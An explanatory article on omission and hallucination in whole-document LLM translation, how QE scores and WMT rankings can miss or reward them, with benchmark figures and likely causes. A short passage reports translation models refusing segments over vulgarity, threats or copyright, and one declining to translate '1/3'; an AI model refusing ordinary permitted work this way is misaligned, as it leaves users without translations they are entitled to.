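# Hallucination in whole-document machine translation by large language models, and why reference-free quality estimation can reward it

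## How language models translate documents and how translations are scored

Machine translation is the use of computer programs to translate text from one human language into another. For most of the field's history, these programs worked on one sentence at a time. The leading systems today are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) describe machine translation as having almost fully moved to LLMs. An LLM can translate a complete article or chapter in a single output, which is called whole-document or one-pass translation. In segment-level translation, a script first splits the document into segments, usually of one sentence to one paragraph, and the model translates them one at a time.

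Is a language model more likely to leave parts out or to hallucinate (write content that the source doesn't support) when it translates a long text in one pass? When developers have no human translation to compare with, they use automatic scores. Do these scores reveal such failures, or can they rank a system that invents content above a more faithful one?

### Token by token

Take a notice of three sentences: "The old bridge closed on Monday. Engineers had found a crack. It will reopen in May." To get it in German, a user sends the model a prompt, which consists of an instruction and the notice itself. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Frequent words usually stay whole and rarer ones fall apart, so "reopen" may become "re" and "open". From these tokens the model computes, for every entry in its vocabulary, the probability that this entry comes next.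 It picks one, say "Die", adds it to the text so far and computes again, which gives "Die alte", then "Die alte Brücke", and so on until it picks a marker that means the text is over. For a prompt x and a translation made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole translation is

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. The user can have the model draw each token at random from these probabilities or, by setting the temperature to zero, always take the most probable one. The procedure doesn't fix the translation's length in advance or keep a separate list of source sentences still to be translated.

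Two limits restrict how much text a model can translate in one reply. The context window is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once, and the prompt and output must fit into it together. The output limit caps the number of tokens in a single reply. It is often much smaller than the context window, so a novel may fit into the window while its translation does not fit into one reply. A translation can also need more tokens than its source. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a comparison of translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took in 2.0 million tokens and produced 3.5 million. Most of the sources were in English, and the output was probably larger mainly because the software splits text in many other languages into more tokens.

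With a whole-document prompt, the model sees all three sentences of the notice while it translates each one into German. Segment-level translation uses three prompts, and the third contains only "It will reopen in May." The German pronoun for "it" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to. The word for bridge is feminine (*die Brücke*), so the translation should begin with *Sie*, but a model given only the third sentence has to guess, and *Es* is a likely guess. A compromise is to include the earlier sentences as context and ask the model to translate only the last one.

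It is hard to say how often context matters. In *Context is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments*, Kim (2025) asked three professional translators to label 809 English sentences with Korean translations by how much context each required. The translators disagreed most about whether a sentence could stand alone or needed its neighbours, and the pronoun "it" was a repeated cause.

### Why the sentence was the unit for so long

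Systems before LLMs learned to translate from parallel text, meaning source sentences paired with their human translations. Whole documents paired with translations were much scarcer, and *Beyond the Sentence* (Appicharla, Gain and colleagues, 2025), a survey of translation with context, names that scarcity as one of the main obstacles to translating anything larger than a sentence. The usual design was the encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network turns the source sentence into numbers and another writes the translation from them. These models also did badly on long inputs, and Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles included long sentences in their 2017 list of six challenges for neural machine translation. Translating one sentence at a time led to wrong pronouns and to terms that changed from one sentence to the next.

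Evaluation also worked mostly sentence by sentence. According to Kim, WMT tried having people score whole documents in 2019, but the scores had too little statistical power and systems often tied. The organisers went back to scoring single sentences, with the surrounding text shown to raters as context. By 2024, that context was ten consecutive sentences.

LLMs removed much of the data problem, because they learn most of what they know about languages from ordinary running text. In *Salute the Classic* (2025), Pang, Ye and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, to translate German into English. The version with 7 billion parameters did best after 100,000 sentence pairs and the one with 13 billion after 10,000; further pairs made both worse. The encoder-decoder model used for comparison did best with 10 million. Although the Llama models are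 small and old, they could also translate documents of up to 512 words, about a page, which is very short by present standards but much longer than a sentence.

Context windows also grew, and by 2023 a user could paste a document into a chat and ask for a translation. Appicharla and colleagues describe an early test on ChatGPT, in which two prompts asked for the whole document in one turn and a third had it translated sentence by sentence within one conversation. All three worked about equally well. With the third prompt, the earlier sentences stayed visible in the conversation, so the result is limited evidence about translating segments in isolation.

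By 2025, WMT distributed its test texts as whole documents and let participants choose whether to split them. The English news articles averaged about 640 words, and the English literary texts were two chapters of a story, together just under 10,000 words. The organisers ran some LLMs themselves at temperature zero, asking for each full document in one output. They went paragraph by paragraph only where a model failed to return the document with its paragraph breaks intact. GPT-4.1 translated 97.1% of the data in one pass, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 95.1%, Anthropic's Claude 4 67.5%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B 27.1%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Kocmi and colleagues attributed the failures to the size of the context window or to lost paragraph breaks. Checking paragraph breaks doesn't catch every omission, since a translation can keep them all and still lose a sentence in the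 middle of a paragraph.

### Three ways of judging a translation

Human judgment is the most trusted. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark each error in a translation, assign it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and rate it minor or major. Each error subtracts points from a perfect score of 0, depending on its severity and category. Suppose the German notice has *Es* where it should have *Sie* and omits the sentence about the crack. If the rater marks the pronoun as a minor error, worth 1 point, and the omission as a major one, worth 5, the translation scores −6. At WMT25, the human translations from English into Korean averaged −1.9 by this method, and the lowest of the rated systems averaged −9.1. For most other languages, the organisers used a simpler protocol, Error Span Annotation, in which raters mark minor and major errors and then score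 the segment from 0 to 100 themselves.

Human rating is slow, and agreement between raters varies widely by language. Raters using the simpler protocol spent an average of 23 to 101 seconds per segment, depending on the language pair. The correlation between different raters of the same material ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.17 for Maasai, with Chinese at 0.23.

A cheaper method compares the output with a reference translation, which a human translator has made from the same source. The oldest score of this kind still in wide use, BLEU, counts how many short word sequences the two share. This is crude. If the reference has *wieder geöffnet* for "reopened" and the system writes *wiedereröffnet*, the system loses credit for a good translation. COMET, a later score, uses a neural network to compare meanings instead of word sequences. It is a learned metric, meaning its developers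 trained it on human ratings to output a quality score.

Reference-free quality estimation (QE) computes a score from only the source and the translation. Some QE systems are learned metrics, such as CometKiwi, a relative of COMET. Others are LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to rate a translation or list its errors. A common LLM judge is GEMBA-ESA, which imitates the 0-to-100 human protocol.

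People use QE mainly because most texts have no reference. They ask a machine to translate a contract or a manual because no translation exists. References are expensive even for a test set, and WMT (2026) announced on its general translation task page that many of that year's language pairs would have none. References are also not always good. At WMT25, the professional translations landed in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them, and a score that measures closeness to a mediocre reference can penalise a better translation. The organisers therefore combined reference-based scores with QE, reasoning that the two fail in different ways.

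### From segment scores to a ranking

All these methods usually produce one score per segment, and to compare systems someone has to combine them. The standard way is to take the mean. If q(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the score of segment i, with source xᵢ and translation yᵢ, then a system's score on a test set of n segments is

Q = (1/n) × [q(x₁, y₁) + q(x₂, y₂) + … + q(xₙ, yₙ)]

and the system ranking is the order of the systems by Q. A mean can absorb a rare disaster. A system that scores 90 on 99 segments and 0 on one that it invented from start to finish averages 89.1, and so ranks above a system that scores a steady 89 throughout. That holds even though the score caught the invented segment and gave it the lowest possible mark.

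The same smoothing appears in real data. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a reference-free LLM judge that works in several passes, and ranks systems by their mean score within each language pair. Adding a pass that checks consistency changed the scores of 2,726 out of 26,885 items, about one in ten, but left the ranking almost unchanged. This stability is useful for comparing systems, but it means the ranking gives little information about whether a particular document was translated in full.

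Because the scores use different scales, Kocmi and colleagues normalised each one before combining them. They subtracted the median over all systems and divided by the distance between the 25th percentile and the best system, so that one very poor system could not compress the differences among the others. They then averaged the normalised scores with equal weight and rescaled the averages so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the number of systems. The organisers used the result, called AutoRank, to choose which systems people would evaluate. Human raters could not cover all 60 systems, so the organisers aimed for 18 per language pair and used the automatic rank as the official result for the rest.

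Developers rely on such scores even more heavily. The company Cohere used GEMBA to compare its North Small Translate model with its rivals on the 2026 test texts, reporting 83.6 points against 81.6 for Mistral Large 3. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere had also used scores of the same family to train the model. They kept machine-made training translations only if these scored above 70, and in a later training stage they used an LLM judge as the reward. Other teams have their system produce several candidate translations and submit the one with the best automatic score.

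A system built in this way has an advantage when a similar score is used to rank it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which reported the automatic results before any human had rated the outputs, included a warning about this bias. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Human raters also found it strong for its size, but they placed it between eighth and twelfth from English into Japanese. The organisers suggest a possible reason for the lower placing, which is that its developers trained it using two automatic scores closely related to those used in AutoRank.

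The organisers announced that for 2026 they would no longer publish a preliminary automatic ranking and would have people rate every system except obviously broken ones. The companion task, in which researchers compete to build better automatic scores, has made judging translations in context a primary focus, according to its page (WMT, 2026). The task's programme, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, includes an audit of how automatic scores treat omissions and additions.

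## What counts as hallucination in a translation

A hallucination is content in a translation that nothing in the source supports. An omission is source content that has no counterpart in the translation. In a mistranslation, the counterpart exists but means something else. The bridge notice has three sentences, about the closure on Monday, the crack and the reopening in May. A German version that adds a protest by residents contains a hallucination, one that leaves out the crack contains an omission, and one that says the bridge reopens in March contains a mistranslation.

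MQM has similar categories under other names. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) had annotators mark an addition wherever a translation "includes information not present in the source". An addition can be a single surplus adjective or an invented paragraph. Output unrelated to its source goes into a separate category, non-translation, together with garbled text.

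Hallucinations are often hard to tell from mistranslations. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) gave annotators a test for this in *HalOmi*, a collection of annotated machine translations in 18 language directions. For a wrong word in the translation, the annotator looks for a source word that it could have come from. The word counts as hallucinated only if no source word shares a category of meaning with it or has any semantic connection to it, and the annotator can think of no reasonable theory that links it to one. "March" for "May" is a mistranslation, since both are months, while a protest has no such link to anything in the notice. The test works well enough on a sentence, but in a source of several thousand words, an annotator could probably find a link for almost any word, and more hallucinations would be labelled as mistranslations.

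Dale and colleagues also graded severity. A hallucination or omission is word-level if it affects one or two words, full if it affects all but perhaps one or two, and partial otherwise. In a translated chapter, "partial" would cover anything from three words to nearly the whole text.

### Coverage as two fractions

Two fractions express source coverage more finely. Divide the source into m units and the translation into n units, for example sentences, and link each source unit to the target units that carry its content. Then

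recall = (source units with at least one link) / m

precision = (target units with at least one link) / n

Omission lowers recall and hallucination lowers precision. With sentences as units, the German versions of the notice come out as follows.

| German version | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Without the sentence about the crack | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| With an extra sentence about a protest | 3/3 | 3/4 |
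| With the protest in place of the crack | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| With March instead of May | 3/3 | 3/3 |

Neither fraction is enough alone, because a translation that stops after the first sentence has perfect precision, and one with an invented chapter at the end can have perfect recall. Even together, the two measures do not detect the wrong month, so a translation can have full coverage and still be bad.

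Models often omit and invent content in the same place. In one English sentence from *HalOmi*, an ice hockey player has "2 goals and 2 assists in Washington's 5-3 win over the Atlanta Thrashers". The Chinese output says roughly that he once received two awards in the game in Atlanta, but did not receive any award. The annotators marked 11 of the 15 English words as omitted, for a recall of 4/15, or 27%. They marked the last clause of the Chinese, 10 of its 29 characters, as hallucinated, for a precision of 19/29, or 66%. They left "two awards" unmarked, presumably because it is a garbled version of the goals and assists. In a full hallucination, both recall and precision usually drop sharply, as when a German fragment about verified documents became "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying."

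The values depend on the size of the units. If the German notice begins "The old bridge closed on Monday after a protest", every sentence still has a link and precision stays at 3/3. Using words as units would expose the invention, but languages differ in their use of articles, auxiliary verbs and prepositions, so even a flawless translation contains words without a counterpart and has a word-level precision below 1. The values for two translations are comparable only if the units and the rules for linking them are the same.

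### From repeated words to plausible details

Researchers first classified hallucinations in encoder-decoder models. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, trained one to translate German into English and distinguished three types:

- Oscillatory hallucinations repeat words or phrases, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."
- Strongly detached hallucinations keep some connection with the source. A complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm.
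- Fully detached hallucinations have no connection with it. An invitation to open the windows and enjoy the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

Professional translators annotated 3,415 outputs, most of which automatic detectors had flagged. They found 294 hallucinations, of which 86 were oscillatory, 90 strongly detached and 118 fully detached. Guerreiro and colleagues did not count omissions. They also excluded mistranslated names, because a wrong name is still an attempt to translate something in the source. Other researchers defined hallucination differently, and *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) notes that the field had no standard taxonomy.

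LLMs fail in other ways. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, cite a survey of 100 translation directions, *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), which found that LLM hallucinations were mostly output in the wrong language, surplus text and failed attempts to translate. Vasileva and Sim, who work at the commercial machine translation provider Language Weaver, revised the older types to fit the LLM output they and their customers were seeing. They call all surplus content "overgeneration" and only the fabricated part "confabulation".

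Their oscillatory type is the same as before. One output repeats the Italian word *aspetta* ("wait") over and over. In a detached overgeneration, all or almost all of the content is absent from the source. Most of those they found in WMT data were comments on the translation or refusals, in which the model apologised for not translating a segment. The models gave vulgar language, threats and copyright as reasons for refusing. One model, asked to translate the fraction "1/3" into Japanese, explained that no translation was needed, then offered an alternative in case the user wanted it written out.

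A partially detached overgeneration is a fluent translation with a chunk of extra text. The extra text can be a prefix such as "Translation into Italian:" or a chatty opening that begins "Certainly!". Vasileva and Sim do not regard these prefixes as critical. Under the stricter annotation instructions that Almaghout and colleagues used, "Here is the translation" is a major error.

The new category is the minimally detached overgeneration, a largely correct translation with a word or two that the source lacks. The Dutch translation of an English sentence about the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" includes *van Noord-Korea*, "North Korea's". In Italian, a view of the sea became a breathtaking view, and a large colour screen became large and bright. Such words fit the style of a hotel listing or a product page, so a reader without the source has no reason to doubt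 them. Everyone can see that a stray "Certainly!" doesn't belong, so the amount of hallucinated text doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it can do.

### Expansions, explanations and true facts

Some words that look like additions are correct translations. In Italian translations that newer LLMs produced in 2025, Vasileva and Sim found the "NSW" in "NSW government architect" expanded to *New South Wales*, and a hospital's "A&E" translated as *pronto soccorso*, the ordinary Italian term for an emergency department. Neither adds content. All three words of *New South Wales* link to the three letters in the source, and precision does not change. Expanding an acronym wrongly is a mistranslation, because the acronym is in the source.

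Added explanations are harder to classify. One model translated "Al's was around the corner" as *il negozio di Al era dietro l'angolo* ("Al's shop was around the corner"). Translators call this explicitation, which means spelling out what readers of the original understand anyway. Vasileva and Sim consider it a trait of good human translators and accept the word "shop" here. The source sentence supports reading Al's as an establishment of some kind, but only the rest of the story can show whether it is a shop, a bar or a garage. An annotator who took the MQM wording literally would mark "shop" as an addition even if Al's is a shop.

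A translator might also add, for Italian readers, that New South Wales is a state in Australia. Nothing in the source supports this, so it is a hallucination by the definition above, although no editor of a travel guide would call it one. The definition is too broad here because it doesn't account for what readers need. Coverage can show that a translation contains extra material, but whether that material is welcome depends on the kind of text and the client. The same gloss could be unacceptable in a contract.

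Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, distinguish factuality, which is agreement with the real world, from faithfulness, which in translation is agreement with the source. In one of their examples, the English speaker "got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs", and the Chinese output adds that the speaker bought it on Tmall, an online marketplace. This detail would be a hallucination even if it were true, because it is not in the source. A faithful translation also keeps the source's factual errors, so if the source names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the translation does too.

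A judge who reads only one sentence can also reach a different verdict from one who reads the whole document. One model expanded "Biden's DOJ" to *il Dipartimento di Giustizia di Biden*. A judge who sees only that sentence needs general knowledge of American institutions to justify the expansion, but the source passage opens with "The Department of Justice", so the document itself contains the full name.

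The insertion of "North Korea's" may be a similar case. The source sentence has only "its", and an article about a nuclear and missile programme has very likely named the country already. Vasileva and Sim present the sentence by itself and classify the insertion as a hallucination that could be politically sensitive. Someone with the whole article might find that the translation only made the pronoun explicit, or that it made a serious error because the article was about another country. Even without the article, the *HalOmi* test would probably not count the name as hallucinated, since an annotator can easily link "its" to a country.

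More context can also make an acceptable translation unacceptable. Under the annotation rules in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020), "My breast hurt badly today" is an acceptable translation from Chinese because the Chinese word can mean breast or chest. In a report about a man's heart attack, the same translation would be wrong.

For whole documents, the definition of a link also needs a rule for whether one source unit can support several target units. Suppose the German notice includes a correct translation of the sentence about the crack and then ends: "The bridge, in which engineers had found a crack, will reopen in May." The crack is a hallucination if this sentence is compared only with the last English sentence, but it has support in the whole English notice. The translation now mentions the crack twice, which can happen when a model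 translates one segment with its neighbours in the prompt. Precision is still perfect if a source unit can support any number of target units, but if it can support only one, the second mention has no counterpart.

Even trained annotators often disagree about what is extra and what is missing. Almaghout and colleagues compared independent rounds of MQM annotation using F1, which is 1 if two annotators always mark overlapping passages with the same category and 0 if they never do. For additions, F1 was 0.26 on translations from WMT 2023 and 0.18 on a newer set of web texts in 70 language pairs. For omissions, it was 0.36 and 0.24. Part of the disagreement is about labels, since one annotator may call an error an addition and another may call it a mistranslation. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger resource for hallucination alone, in which professional translators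 marked the affected passages in 350,959 samples across 38 language pairs.

### How often models hallucinate

Some of the highest recent hallucination rates come from HalloMTBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues at Alibaba and Tianjin University built for their 2025 paper. They tested 17 models on translation from English into 11 languages. The rates ran from 33.19% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to nearly 58%, except for ByteDance's Seed-X-PPO-7B, at 83.99%. These rates are high because of how Wu and colleagues chose the test items, and they don't show how often the models hallucinate in ordinary translation.

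The benchmark draws on about 4 million English texts from WMT and a web corpus. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each translated every text, which gave 16 million translations. Three LLM judges checked each translation, and professional linguists reviewed those that at least two judges flagged as containing a hallucination. The linguists confirmed and classified 5,435 cases, whose source texts became the benchmark. A model's hallucination rate on the benchmark is therefore its rate on texts where at least one of the four models had already hallucinated, not its rate in ordinary use. The confirmed cases make up about 0.03% of the original 16 million translations, or one in 3,000, which is probably too low because the judges will have missed some hallucinations.

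The benchmark also defines hallucination broadly. Wu and colleagues count invented content, repetition, text in the wrong language and untranslated text, but they have no category for omission. In the collection, 69.2% of GPT-4o-mini's failures were in the wrong language. Most of these would not be hallucinations in the sense used here, since a Spanish translation in place of a Portuguese one can still be faithful to its source. For Qwen3-Max, 68.8% of the failures were invented additions.

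The ranking of the 17 models also calls for some caution, because the three judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were among the models tested, and two of them ranked second and third best. Their verdicts agreed with the linguists' on 93.68% of the known invented additions and on almost all cases of the other types. But that check used only confirmed hallucinations, so it doesn't show how often the judges flag a hallucination where there is none or are lenient toward their own output.

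In the same data, the hallucination rate across the unselected translations was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters, then rose again as the texts grew longer. Five hundred characters is less than a hundred words of English, so this is only weak evidence about whole documents.

Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, come closer to a rate in ordinary use, at least for news. They had ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Llama 2, translate about 500,000 randomly chosen English news sentences into each of five languages. They automatically scored each translation from 1 to 5 for similarity in meaning to its source, and counted anything at or below 2.5 as a hallucination. The rate was 0.01% for German, 0.04% for Czech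 and Russian, 0.08% for Icelandic and 0.46% for Chinese. Native speakers who checked the flagged sentences in a companion sample found severe errors in 87% of the German ones and 97% of the Chinese. But the method would miss most smaller hallucinations, because a sentence with an added "North Korea's" would hardly ever score that low. One model's weak languages evidently don't predict another's, since Chinese had the highest rate here but the fewest cases of all 11 languages in HalloMTBench, only 51.

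Small general-purpose models do much worse. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B-IT, a 2-billion-parameter Google model from 2024, on about 900 English texts per target language. An LLM judge found hallucinations in 19% of the translations into Chinese, 29% into Russian, 31% into Japanese and 42% into Arabic. The translations were not preselected for failure, but the definition of hallucination again included output in the wrong language, empty output and refusals.

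How often a translation contains hallucinations can depend as much on the language as on the model. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) describes LLM translations into English from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages with very little digital text. Hallucinations were common with every model, and in many cases the output for the entire set of medical conversations was invented. Some of the invented text was random, and some was on the right topic but unrelated to the source sentence. In other cases the model translated the sentence but added content that wasn't in the source.

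Figures on omissions are scarcer. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) reports that omissions marked by human annotators in system outputs from WMT 2024 made up 0.2% of the characters in one language pair and 1.1% in another. In the 70-pair collection of web texts, which includes some human translations, Almaghout and colleagues found omissions more frequent than additions, and mistranslations more frequent than either. This suggests that invented content is rarer than omitted content in passages of around 140 words.

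None of these rates comes from the leading models of late 2026, and almost all of them describe short texts. A low rate per sentence can still be a high rate per document. If each sentence has a probability p of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the probability that a document of n sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 500 sentences, very roughly two chapters of a novel, ALMA's German rate of 0.01% gives about a 5% chance of at least one hallucination, and its Chinese rate of 0.46% gives about a 90% chance. This calculation applies when the model translates the document sentence by sentence. When it translates the whole document in a single pass, the errors may not be independent, and the rate per sentence may change as the output grows.

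## Why translating a long text in one pass invites omission and invention

If a model were equally likely to drop any sentence, it would drop more sentences from a long document than from a short one, but the same share on average. One-pass translation is therefore riskier than segment-level translation only if the probability of dropping a sentence rises with the length of the text or the sentence's distance from the beginning. The way language models generate text gives some reason to expect this, and experiments with small and older models have found signs of it.

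### How a slip becomes permanent

In compact form, the probability of a translation y of a source x is

P(y | x) = ∏ P(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x)

Here y₍<t₎ stands for all the tokens before yₜ, and ∏ means the product of the factors for all steps t. The formula has no term that tracks which source sentences have already been translated, so the model has to infer this at every step by comparing the source with its translation so far.

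Suppose the model has translated the first sentence of the bridge notice. It can now begin the sentence about the crack, jump ahead to the reopening, or output the end marker. Say these options have probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%. The model will usually continue with the crack, but if it jumps ahead, no later step checks for the gap. The German text then covers only the closure on Monday and the reopening in May. It looks just like a finished translation of a two-sentence notice, so the end marker becomes very likely. The model could still add the crack afterwards, but human translators rarely insert a missing sentence out of order, so the training data probably contains few examples of this.

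Invented content also stays in the text. If the model wrongly writes that residents protested, the protest becomes part of y₍<t₎, and a sentence about what the protesters wanted becomes a natural continuation. The translation can move further from the source even while every new token fits the text before it.

The formula can even make an incomplete translation more probable than a complete one. Every factor is at most 1, so each extra token lowers the product or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the German sentence about the crack needs 15 tokens and the most probable token has a probability of 80% at each step. The probability of that exact wording is 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%, and multiplying by the 95% chance of starting the sentence gives 3.3%. Skipping the sentence has a probability of 4%. Including the crack is still far more likely overall, but that 95% is divided among many possible wordings. A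 model that picks one token at a time never compares the two complete translations. Beam search, which many older systems use, keeps several partial translations and looks for the most probable one, so it can choose the translation that omits the crack unless it corrects for length.

### The same talks in longer and longer pieces

Comparing long documents with short ones would confuse length with difficulty, so Peng, Bawden and Yvon (2024), in *Investigating Length Issues in Document-level Machine Translation*, used the same English TED talks at every length. They cut the talks into single sentences, then into pieces of about 256 tokens, and so on up to 2,048. Two systems translated each piece into French in one pass, and the researchers joined the translated pieces and scored the complete talks against human translations.

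The results are history by now, because both systems are old. One was a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB, an encoder-decoder model from Meta that covers 200 languages. The other was TowerBase-7B, a translation model built on Llama 2. These are the scores for the 2014 talks, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Length of each piece | NLLB, BLEU | NLLB, brevity penalty | TowerBase, BLEU | TowerBase, brevity penalty |
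|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 45.1 | 0.97 | 43.4 | 0.98 |
| 256 tokens | 33.9 | 0.82 | 44.0 | 0.96 |
| 512 tokens | 14.6 | 0.44 | 42.9 | 0.96 |
| 1,024 tokens | 8.8 | 0.56 | 38.5 | 0.98 |
| 2,048 tokens | – | – | 24.0 | 0.97 |

The brevity penalty is the part of BLEU that lowers the score of a translation that is too short. If the translation has c tokens and the reference has r, and c is smaller than r, the penalty is

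exp(1 − r/c)

and otherwise it is 1, which means no reduction. For a single text, a value of 0.44 corresponds to a translation about 55% as long as the reference. NLLB was therefore leaving out a large part of the talks at 512 tokens, which is less than a page of English.

TowerBase's translations stayed almost full length, yet its score at 2,048 tokens was little more than half its score on single sentences. Some of that length was repetition. Peng and colleagues found long repeated word sequences in 1% of TowerBase's pieces at 256 tokens and 64% at 2,048. For NLLB, the share rose from 4% to 81%. The repeated text was usually near the end. A repeated passage in a translation of normal length has probably replaced something in the source, so TowerBase was probably omitting and hallucinating at once.

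To test the effect of position, the researchers chose sentences from the final parts of long talks. The cuts fell in different places at each piece length, so the same sentence could come early in one input and late in another. Where the COMET scores differed significantly, the sentence nearly always scored higher in the earlier position, with three exceptions across the two systems and their fine-tuned versions. The largest gap for TowerBase was 26.3 points on a 100-point scale. But a sentence can be 1,500 tokens into a piece only if the piece is long, so the test doesn't fully separate position from length.

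The study covers one language pair and one kind of text. Peng and colleagues expect worse results for harder language pairs, since English and French have plenty of training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Long-Text Translation with Large Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2024) tested several languages and text types and also found that LLM performance fell as documents grew longer.

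### One Chinese novel and seven open-weight models

Newer models can handle longer inputs than TowerBase, but many also get worse beyond a certain length. In *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) randomly picked one Chinese novel from the training data of a 2024 WMT literary translation task. No model they tested could write a whole book in one reply, so they cut the novel into pieces of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and had the models translate each piece into English in one pass.

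The seven models were EuroLLM-9B, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Aya Expanse (8 and 32 billion), and Qwen2.5 (14 and 72 billion). The scoring method, SEGALE, automatically matches source sentences with their translations, scores the matched pairs, and gives the worst possible score to any sentence without a match.

Most of the models got sharply worse at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and the share of unmatched sentences rose as quality fell. At 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM stopped translating and wrote a summary of the passage in English. The only clear exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which stayed much more stable at all four lengths. Its quality improved slightly up to 4,000 tokens, perhaps because it could use the additional context.

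Some of the decline may come from hard limits on length. Most of these models can write at most 8,000 tokens in one reply, and EuroLLM only 4,000. *Multilingual Contextualization of Large Language Models for Document-Level Machine Translation* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives EuroLLM's context window as 4,096 tokens. An input of 4,000 tokens would leave almost no room for the translation, though the exact number depends on how each model's software splits the text. The summary may therefore have resulted from a nearly full window, or from a source that no longer fitted. Limits can't explain the whole decline, however. Qwen2.5-14B has the same limits as the 72-billion-parameter version but wasn't among the exceptions, so the larger model was evidently better at using the available space.

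It is also unclear how much of the decline was omission. Wang and colleagues report a null-alignment ratio, which counts both source sentences without a translation and translated sentences without a source. Omission and hallucination can therefore produce the same ratio, whereas recall and precision would distinguish them. EuroLLM's summary must have left out much of its source, but the ratio doesn't show whether the other models dropped parts of the novel, added to it or did both. The test also used only one book, and because it came from a published training set, some of the models may have seen it together with its translation.

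### Losing the place in the source

A model that has to find the next source sentence at every step can pick the wrong one. Novels contain many similar sentences, such as "He shook his head." Suppose this sentence occurs on two pages. After translating the first occurrence, the model could continue with the text that follows the second and omit everything in between. When it reaches the second occurrence, it could also go back to the text that follows the first, translating the same pages again and possibly getting stuck in a loop.

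Models find relevant text through attention, which gives every earlier token a weight when the model computes the next one. Peng and colleagues point out that a longer input spreads these weights over more tokens, although the model still needs most of the weight on the few it is translating. They offer this as a likely explanation for their results but did not measure the weights.

Research on older models shows what it might look like when a model loses its place in the source. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) calculates how much each source word contributes to each translated word. In a normal translation, the most influential source words change as the output advances, but during a hallucination the pattern of contributions stays roughly the same, with unusually strong contributions from the beginning of the source.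 The models studied were encoder-decoder models translating single sentences. An LLM has the source and its own output in one sequence, so it may behave differently.

Losing its place is a plausible reason for an LLM to omit or invent text, though the evidence is indirect. Studies of long contexts in general suggest other ways this could happen. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for long texts, cites a finding that language models give too little weight to distant text. In one-pass translation, the source sentence being translated is always about one document length back, because the output grows about as fast as the model moves through the source. This could explain why longer texts are harder, but it would affect the beginning of a document as much as the end. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), a study of matching classical texts with their translations, cites a finding that models use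 the middle of a long context less reliably than its edges. That would make the middle of a document the worst part. The TED experiment points to the end instead, but it tested only sentences from late in the talks, so it can't rule out a weak middle.

### Relying on its own output

A translation model learns to predict the next word of a human translation, so during training the text before that word is nearly always good. When the model translates on its own, it continues from its own output, which may contain mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Peng and colleagues list it among the likely causes because an early mistake can affect more text when the output is longer.

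Several studies have measured how much a model draws on the source and how much on its own text. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), researchers gave a model the beginning of a translation and let it continue. The beginning came from the correct human translation, from the model itself, or from the translation of an unrelated sentence. Given an unrelated beginning, even a very short one, the model tended to start hallucinating. The influence of the source then stayed spread widely over its words instead of concentrating on the relevant ones.

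*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports a more direct test, in which researchers provoked hallucinations by inserting a meaningless token into the translation so far. They counted an output as hallucinated if its BLEU score fell from above 20 without the token to below 3 with it. During these hallucinations, a model trained on a single language pair made little use of the source.

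Both experiments used encoder-decoder models and began with a disturbance that the researchers introduced. In the 2020 results, the models used the source more when they continued from their own text than when they continued from the human translation, so a model's own output doesn't necessarily draw it away from the source. The danger may come mainly when that output already contains an error, such as a skipped passage or an invented sentence.

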